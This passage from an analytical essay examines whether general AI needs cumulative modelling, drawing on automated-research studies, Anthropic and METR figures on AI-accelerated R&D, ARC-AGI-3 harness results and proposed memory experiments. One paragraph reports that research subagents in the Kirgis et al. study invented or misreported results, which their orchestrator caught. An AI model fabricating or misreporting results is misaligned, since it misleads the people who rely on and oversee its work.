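The number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of facts. If each of the six specialists holds 1,000 facts, there are about 18 million pairs of facts, and 15 million of them join facts that different specialists hold. Nearly all of these are irrelevant to the bakery, and it is hard to find the few dozen that matter without examining the rest. Some conclusions also depend on three or four facts together.

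Fodor doubted that anyone understood how the mind finds such connections. But a single network with 6,000 facts faces the same problem as an assembly. People often miss connections too, and many shopkeepers have probably signed a lease without asking about roadworks. To be as general as a person, an assembly would need to notice about as much as a competent person does.

### What could do the integrating

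A language model is the obvious candidate. It could process all six reports in one context, and it might well generate the question of whether the customers use the bridge, because people have written a lot about roadworks that hurt local businesses. Like a person, it wouldn't need to examine 15 million pairs of facts.

An experiment on automated research gives some idea of how well this works. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had language models work on research projects for days at a time, with an orchestrator that could delegate to subagents. The researchers found five cases of subagents inventing or misreporting results, and the orchestrator caught them all. It was much worse at judging which facts mattered. A subagent that reviewed the draft papers pointed out many of the faults that human experts later considered most damaging,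 such as hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor complaints. The orchestrator gave all the complaints similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats.

A language model that can work out what a lease means for a flour delivery must already contain information about law, baking and transport. When such a model coordinates the specialist systems, much of the combination's generality comes from the model, and the specialists are more like tools. The combination then has more in common with a single large predictor than with Minsky's society.

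A shared store of notes would spread the work more evenly. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system from Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, used a "blackboard" on which separate programs for sounds, words and grammar posted their guesses. Each program responded only to the guesses it could use. In the bakery, the news reader would post the bridge closure for all the specialists, and the forecaster would only have to recognise that the closure affected its own estimate. This reduces Fodor's problem, but only if each specialist can interpret what the others post.

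A blackboard, like any external memory, can persist after a task ends, but a system may keep notes without learning much from them. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI let leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, write down lessons as they played a complex board game. The models played no better after 30 trials.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a market could combine what separate agents know, without an orchestrator. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained the principle in 1945 using the example of tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, although most of them don't know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The rent on the shop by the river may be low for a similar reason, if other tenants have heard about the bridge. But the forecaster can't tell the reason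 from the rent alone, so can't use it to correct the figure of 900. A market also depends on people or agents to work out what events imply, although it rewards them for doing so. The rent reflects the closure only after some tenant has worked out that it means fewer customers.

Whether the integrator is a cumulative modeller depends on what it retains. A frozen language model that starts each job with an empty context would open the second bakery without having learned anything from the first. If the integrator instead turned the shared notes into rules about bridges and market days and used them in the next town, the assembly as a whole would be a cumulative modeller, even though none of the specialists was. Drexler's catalogue could also be one if the development service used what it learned from one service to improve others. A market is a more doubtful case because, although firms that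 learn from their mistakes tend to survive, their knowledge remains scattered among them.

A working assembly would therefore refute one part of premise 5, that joining narrow systems can't supply cumulative modelling. It wouldn't necessarily count against premise 3, because the assembly might work by carrying lessons from one task to the next. An assembly that carried nothing over could still be general if its orchestrator already contained enough information to find the important connections in any new town, which is the same bet that advocates of a frozen predictor make.

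### Algorithms that build AI

Rather than have researchers combine the parts by hand, Clune would have them build an AI-generating algorithm, a program that learns how to produce general AI. He bases his case partly on the history of machine learning. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed only the visual features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they trained entire vision systems from data, which worked better. Clune expects learned designs to replace hand-made ones for learning systems too.

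His algorithm would have to find a good network architecture, a good learning method, and good environments to learn in. By 2019, automatic searches had already produced image-classification architectures that beat the best human designs. Researchers had also trained networks to learn new tasks, as with the network that learns about each new coin while its weights stay fixed.

The environments are the least studied part, and Clune thinks they are probably the hardest. A program that plays Go against itself faces an opponent that improves as it does, but playing Go will never teach it to drive or write poetry. Developers can't simply select whatever does best on an intelligence test. Nobody could breed intelligent bacteria by giving them IQ tests, because the scores would give no guidance until their descendants were about as intelligent as a child. A score can also mislead. Microwave ovens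 came out of work on radar, and a programme that rewarded engineers for heating food a little faster each year would probably never have led to them.

Clune and his collaborators tried a different approach with an algorithm named POET. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on easy ground and repeatedly alters the course, adding gaps, stumps and rougher terrain. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it regularly tries out walkers from one course on another. Some walkers mastered courses they couldn't learn through direct training, but walking was the only skill they learned.

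Evolution is Clune's best evidence that a far more general result is possible, because this "remarkably unintelligent algorithm" produced the human mind. So a builder can produce a general system that contains a model of the world without being general or containing such a model itself. But evolution needed what Clune calls unfathomable amounts of computation. A builder with little information about which designs are promising has to try a great many of them. Clune thought AI-generating algorithms were more likely than hand design to produce general AI first, but was highly uncertain.

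### AI systems as AI researchers

The systems that now help build their successors have much more information to work with than evolution did. They are language models with broad skills, so their success would show that a system can build something more general than itself, but not that a strictly narrow system can build a general one.

Public tests show rapid progress in some of the necessary skills. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a benchmark that asks them to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, and they reached the top of it fifteen months later. Such tests don't measure how much AI speeds up the development of new models, so Anthropic has also tried to measure that effect in its own work.

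Its index rates research and development tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any person involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that a model "leads" at AL4, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude worked at this level in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, AI did large parts of the task under close direction or worked more independently. No area reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says this level would require AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

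These are Anthropic's own figures, from a prototype based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky. The 26% also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much of the progress it accounts for. If people still choose which ideas to pursue, the remaining 74% may include most of the important decisions.

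An outside assessment followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this number very uncertain. It also warned that the scores cover tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

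Outsiders can't verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, on METR's assessment, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

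According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains, rating themselves on average about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR considered these informal ratings very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 12 times as fast, the project still takes about 54% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

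Most of this evidence concerns engineering and well-defined tasks. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI can answer open-ended research questions by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model was trained on. Claude had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on its own usage, and more money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

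The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing systems, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

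The science was much weaker. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, inconclusive tests. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left. It concluded in its paper that no such method could work, which one grader compared to proof by example. Both agents also forgot instructions as the days went on, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, the new agent found better data but failed in many of the same ways.

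Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. They note that AI may progress mostly by improving measurable scores, which agents already do well, rather than through open-ended research.

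The failures suggest that the builder may need some cumulative modelling too. Over six days, these agents lost track of their instructions and didn't revise their overall plan when experiments failed. The researchers disagree about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to commit to conclusions too early. Evolution worked without foresight because it produced vastly more variants than any laboratory could test. A research agent with limited resources has to learn more from each attempt.

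### What the successor would have to contain

If automated research produced an AGI, we would know how it was produced, but not which of its features made it general. Clune's list of components that general AI might need includes models of the world, causal reasoning, planning and efficient continual learning. He thinks an automatic search could discover these components, or something better, without people having to design them, but he doesn't claim that a general system could work without them.

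The search's results will depend on the environments it uses. If those environments never reward an ability, such as the ability to keep learning, nothing makes the search favour it, as with Nayebi's untested differences.

Even a search that rewards learning may produce different learning mechanisms. Clune describes some networks that learn during use with fixed weights, and others whose connections change with activity. The networks with changing connections did better on some problems that required remembering a lot of information. His group also trained a network that could learn 600 tasks in succession while largely avoiding catastrophic forgetting. An AI-generating algorithm could therefore produce a general system that uses either mechanism.

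The definition of a cumulative modeller applies to a single learner, so it would not cover a line of successors, however much each model improved on the last. The line might still look like a cumulative modeller, much like the company that keeps replacing its frozen models.

Present methods suggest what automated researchers would build first. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist writes that the abilities of modern AI come mostly from training one predictor on a very large amount of data, and that developers then use other techniques to bring out particular skills. An automated laboratory that kept to this method would produce better predictors, and it might freeze their weights at release, as people do now. But its researchers, human or artificial, might conclude that the method had reached its limits and build a system that learns continuously.

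## Evidence that would tell the positions apart

A system that handles unfamiliar tasks would meet most definitions of general intelligence, but its success alone would not show what made it general. The positions differ more clearly on what should happen when someone erases a system's memory, moves it to a new domain or removes one of its senses.

| Position | Unfamiliar environments | Memory erased between tasks | Transfer between domains | Missing senses |
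|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence needs cumulative modelling | The system needs less experience in each new related environment | The savings disappear | Lessons carry over wherever the same regularity holds | Serious gaps if experience must be physical, few if text counts |
| One large predictor is enough | The system copes from the start if its training was broad enough | Little changes, because the weights hold most of what it needs | Good between subjects that the training data connected, with no improvement through use | Gaps only where people rarely describe the missing experience |
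| A combination of narrow systems is enough | The system copes if the task divides into parts that its specialists can do | The effect depends on what the integrator had stored | Poor unless something connects the specialists | One specialist with the right sensor fills the gap |
| AI can build a general successor | The successor has to cope, but the builder does not | The builder may repeat failed designs | Depends on the successor's design | Depends on the successor's design |

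These expectations follow from the arguments, but few proponents have committed to a particular result. The column on erased memory is the most useful because an experimenter can erase a model's memory without changing anything else about it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, is the closest thing to a public test of the first two columns. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026.

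According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), each turn the game displays one or more grids of 64 × 64 coloured cells, the player's progress, and a list of available actions, such as moving in a direction, clicking on a cell or undoing a move. The game doesn't explain what the shapes represent, what the actions do or how to complete a level. A game's levels share basic rules, but later ones add new objects and constraints. As *VISTA* (2026) points out, the player therefore has to carry what it has worked out from one level to the next and keep revising it. This is a small version of what cumulative modelling requires.

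A score on ARC-AGI-3 is not the percentage of games that a system completes. It depends on how many actions the system needed for each level, compared with a human baseline, and an unfinished level earns nothing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the rule at launch was

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a system spends computing before each move doesn't lower its score.

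The rule has become more generous since then. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, uses the median of the players who completed the level. A system can now also earn up to 115% on a level by beating the baseline, according to *VISTA*. People have solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

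When the benchmark launched, the top AI score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. That figure is a revision; The Decoder reported at the time that Opus 4.6 had scored 0.25% and that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning.

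Scores have continued to rise. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports lower scores with the Standard harness: 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, which scores 97.5% with an adapter.

These results count against the expectation that frozen models would fail in unfamiliar environments, though it is less certain how unfamiliar the games are. ARC Prize keeps the games in its main test set from the public, but developers can still train models on similar puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions a private test with puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved less, so training on similar games may explain part of its gain on ARC-AGI-3.

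However, a model that is good at static puzzles may still be bad at exploring. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires exploration.

### What the two harnesses remember

Runs with the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness use the same weights but differ in how much of its own past the model can access.

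In July, OpenAI reported that the official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 grids. In a long game, the model would no longer see how it had completed the early levels unless it had written this down. ARC Prize intends the model to decide what to preserve in its notes, and says the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game.

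The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction.

OpenAI first tried these two settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. With the new settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level using the official harness. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with these findings.

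The two best-known figures for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, so effort made a large difference only with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

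A likely reason is that a model that loses its reasoning has to work out much of the game again on every turn, instead of applying conclusions it has already reached. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each action once it could see its earlier thoughts. Lost reasoning doesn't explain everything, though, because with the Standard harness Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort.

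Since the weights are the same, the gap must come from information outside them. This is good evidence for one part of premise 3, that a general agent has to retain what it learns about a new environment, however broad its training was. It is also evidence against the idea that all useful learning has to change the weights. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even at games AI could solve.

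But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of memory, because the adapter changes two things at once. Compaction may help partly because, according to OpenAI, models perform slightly worse when their context is nearly full. ARC Prize also can't see Astra's reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether it contains a unified model of the game or just a long record of earlier thoughts.

Neither harness tests a model with no memory. Even the Standard harness is much less limiting than H.M.'s amnesia, since the model can always read its own notes. In both harnesses the memory serves only a single game, so someone who thinks a frozen predictor is enough can regard it as working memory, like the memory the boat-piloting robot needed for one voyage. The gap therefore gives little information about whether knowledge has to build up over months.

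### Notes that work like a model

Astra's visible notes give a better idea of what it retained. According to ARC Prize, Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions it planned to take. One note gave the turn number and the player's coordinates, followed by "empty, facing west", where "empty" meant that the player was carrying nothing. Other notes linked each control to the spot on the grid that operated it.

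ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

This resembles Thórisson and Talbot's mechanism, but Astra's weights stayed the same throughout. If cumulative modelling requires only a growing body of explicit models, a network with fixed weights and somewhere to write can apparently do much of it.

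However, Astra made a new set of tools for each game. A cumulative modeller should notice that patrols in one game behave like patrols in another, and start the second game with a model it had already tested. ARC-AGI-3 scores each game separately, so a system gets no credit for doing this.

Small models can also benefit from writing programs. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to "The Duck", Tufa Labs' entry, in which a small open-source language model treats each game as an interactive coding problem. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the runners-up, says they finished 1.40 points behind.

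ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also offers some evidence about combined systems. It lists one called DreamTeam, in which six agents with fixed roles share a set of files and a world model in the form of a program, which they build and revise as they play. In May 2026, DreamTeam scored 38.1% on the public games, while an adapted version of OpenClaw, a harness with memory and tools for running code, scored 5.2%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that memory and tools are not enough unless the system organises what it stores. DreamTeam is closer to a cumulative modeller than to a set of specialists that only pass messages, so its success doesn't show that a combined system can do without a shared model.

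Harnesses can also contain knowledge that people put there. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness built by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the competence on the first game came from the people who built the harness. Chollet therefore distinguishes between harnesses made for a particular benchmark and settings that a company offers for any task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Retained reasoning and compaction are general settings, so it is reasonable to count them as part of the system.

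### Testing what a system has learned

A player can finish a game without learning all its rules. To find out what the player has learned, an experimenter has to test it on something the game did not require, as in the experiments with taxi routes and orbits.

Warrier and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general procedure called WorldTest. The player first explores an environment with no goal or score. It then takes a test in a related but different environment, without being told beforehand what the test will involve. The procedure makes no assumptions about how the player represents the world, so it can compare people with any kind of AI.

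AutumnBench is a set of 43 small grid worlds, each with three kinds of test, for 129 tests in all. The player has to fill in a hidden part of a sequence of events, plan a way to reach a given state, or detect that the rules have changed. In a world where plants grow when water touches them, for example, a player who understands this can predict where a plant will appear, grow one in a chosen spot, and notice when water no longer makes plants grow.

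Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and three leading AI models of the time. The people did better, and giving the models more computation helped in some worlds but not in others. This is evidence that the AI systems of 2025 had trouble forming a model of a world that they could reuse for several purposes. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen a lot since then, so newer systems may not have the same trouble. But high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show that they have overcome it, because a player needs to learn only the rules that help it win.

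WorldTest comes closer than ARC-AGI-3 to measuring the kind of transfer that matters in this dispute. But it only tests transfer from one environment to a closely related one, not whether the player would learn a tenth environment faster than the first.

A model may fail at a visual game because it can't work out the rules or because it can't make sense of the picture. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of games about discovering rules, removes the second possibility by presenting its games as text. It also compares how well models play with and without being told the rules. If a model plays well only when it is told the rules, its weakness is in discovering them.

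The researchers also made text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, using short strings of characters instead of grids. They could not reproduce every puzzle exactly, because some of the logic depends on space. In the text versions, people no longer had the efficiency advantage they had in the original games. This suggests that some of that advantage came from vision and spatial reasoning rather than a better method of discovering rules.

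According to OpenAI, models receive each frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game as text, so they have to work out from thousands of colour codes what a person sees at a glance. Astra's success shows that a system can manage without anything like human vision in a world as simple as this one, but it doesn't show whether a system could learn a physical task such as folding laundry that way.

### Memory that lasts beyond one task

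In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at zero for long-term memory storage. Models can now work on a task for much longer without losing track of it, thanks to retained reasoning, compaction and better notes. Whether this deserves a higher score depends on what counts as long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a large context as a way to compensate for missing long-term memory rather than a form of it. A system that kept useful notes for months would be harder to score, because it would meet the practical requirement that new knowledge last.

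Epoch AI's board-game test showed that a model can have somewhere to keep notes and still not learn from them. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were forgetful too. These failures fit the view that frozen models learn poorly over long periods. But they may reflect the particular models and harnesses tested. GPT-5.6 Sol also seemed unable to learn much on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed two settings.

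METR's time horizons offer more indirect evidence. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds how often an AI model succeeds at tasks of each length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person eight hours, however long the model itself takes.

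Long tasks usually require a worker to remember decisions and discoveries made along the way, so rising time horizons are evidence that context and notes can support a lot of work. Time horizons don't measure learning from one task to the next, because the model starts each task from scratch. A task may also be long because it involves a lot of familiar work, like the tasks of Byrnes's imaginary programmer.

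In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. That is two days of work, whereas Patel saw his human editors improve over months. Even an accurate horizon of several weeks would not show that the model had become better at its job in that time.

### An experiment with three kinds of memory

None of these tests compares the same model with and without what it learned in earlier environments. An experiment that did so would use a series of unfamiliar games with some rules in common. Suppose that researchers invent 20 games in which heavy objects sink and anything that touches a blue wire gets power. The games look different and have different goals, so a player can't reuse a solution, only the rules. One model then plays the whole series under three conditions:

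- *Memory kept.* The model's reasoning and summaries pass from each game to the next.
- *Memory erased.* The harness clears everything after each game, but the model remembers normally during a game.
- *Notes only.* The harness clears the context after each game, but the model can read files that it wrote earlier.

The researchers count the actions the model needs in the last few games. If it needs 100 actions per game with its memory erased, 40 with its memory kept and 50 with notes, then memory saves 60 actions per game and notes save 50, so the notes preserve about 83% of the benefit.

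Experimenters should erase the memory between games, not during them, because all sides would expect a model that forgot each move to fail, as the agent without memory usually did in Yamin and colleagues' maze.

The choice of games also matters. Yamin and colleagues call two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are good in both, whatever the goal. A player gains nothing by remembering which of two such environments it is in. The series should therefore include games that look alike but require opposite actions, so that a player has to remember how to recognise each kind. The series should also be too long for the whole record to fit in the model's context, because otherwise the model could keep everything without unifying any of it.

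Some of the improvement might come from practice with the controls. To measure this, the researchers could have the model play another series of games with no rules in common, and subtract any improvement there. They should also vary the order of the games, in case the later ones are easier. People should play the same series too, because if they don't get faster either, the games contain nothing worth remembering.

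The claim that general intelligence needs cumulative modelling would be in doubt if erasing the model's memory did not affect its performance. Suppose people needed 100 actions in the first game and 40 in the last, while the model needed about 40 in every game, with or without its memory. A frozen model would then perform as well as a practised person without having practised. Defenders of the claim could reply that the model had been trained on similar games and had nothing left to learn. This is plausible for one series of games, but it would become less convincing if researchers kept inventing stranger games and getting the same result.

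If the model instead needed 100 actions in every game with its memory erased, but continued to improve with its memory intact, that would count against the view that broad training makes learning during use unnecessary. Advocates of a single predictor could reply that a larger model, or one with more varied training, would not need the memory. Their case would be stronger if they could show that the benefit of memory shrinks from one generation of models to the next. They could also blame the harness, and OpenAI's experience shows that this is sometimes correct.

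A further condition would test whether the weights have to change. After each game, the researchers would train a copy of the model on its own experience and clear its context. If the model with notes did as well as this copy over a long series, that would count against Byrnes's view that new concepts require new weights. He could answer that the games required only new combinations of old concepts, which he already thinks a frozen model can handle. To rule that out, the researchers would need each game to require a concept that the player could form only by building on concepts from earlier games, as the concept of an eigenvector builds on that of a matrix.

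If the model with notes stopped improving after ten games while the retrained copy continued, the result would count against the view that learning in context is enough. Its defenders could reply that the model took poor notes and that a later model would take better ones. Researchers could check this by giving the model notes written by an expert. If it still fell behind the retrained copy, the problem would be its ability to use notes.

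A similar experiment could test a combination of narrow systems, as long as no broadly trained language model coordinates them. If the combination handled each new game as well as a person does and kept nothing from earlier games, premise 5 would lose much of its support. Defenders of the premise might argue that the coordinating software contained the general knowledge, but they would have to show where in the software it was. If the combination failed, its designers could still argue that it needed another narrow system.

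When a narrow AI builds another system, only the new system needs to take the test. If the new system did well only when it kept its memory, that would show that the narrow AI had built something that depends on cumulative modelling. A failure would prove little, because the narrow AI's next design might succeed.

Games on a grid are a poor test of whether a system needs physical senses. Researchers could instead give the same camera and robot arm to one system trained mainly on text and another trained mainly on video, and count how many attempts each needs to learn a series of related physical tasks. If the system trained on text learned just as quickly, the narrow version of premise 4 would be hard to defend. Its supporters could still point out that the text came from people with bodies, but they would be conceding that a machine can get this knowledge without having a body of its own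 during training.

All these experiments would use simplified worlds. ARC Prize warns that its own games have fixed rules and clear goals, and does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will focus on tasks that require new ideas. Such tasks would be closer to what Byrnes has in mind, but the benchmark could still fail to test whether a system learns from one task to the next.

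Bakshi would not accept any single experiment as decisive. Bakshi proposes 23 constraints on general intelligence and argues that progress on one is not progress on the others. A list this long makes it easy to accept a surprising result and still deny that the system is general. To guard against this, Bakshi states five predictions, each with a type of benchmark and a result that would refute it. The other participants could do the same for the series of games by predicting how many actions the model will need in the last game under each condition.
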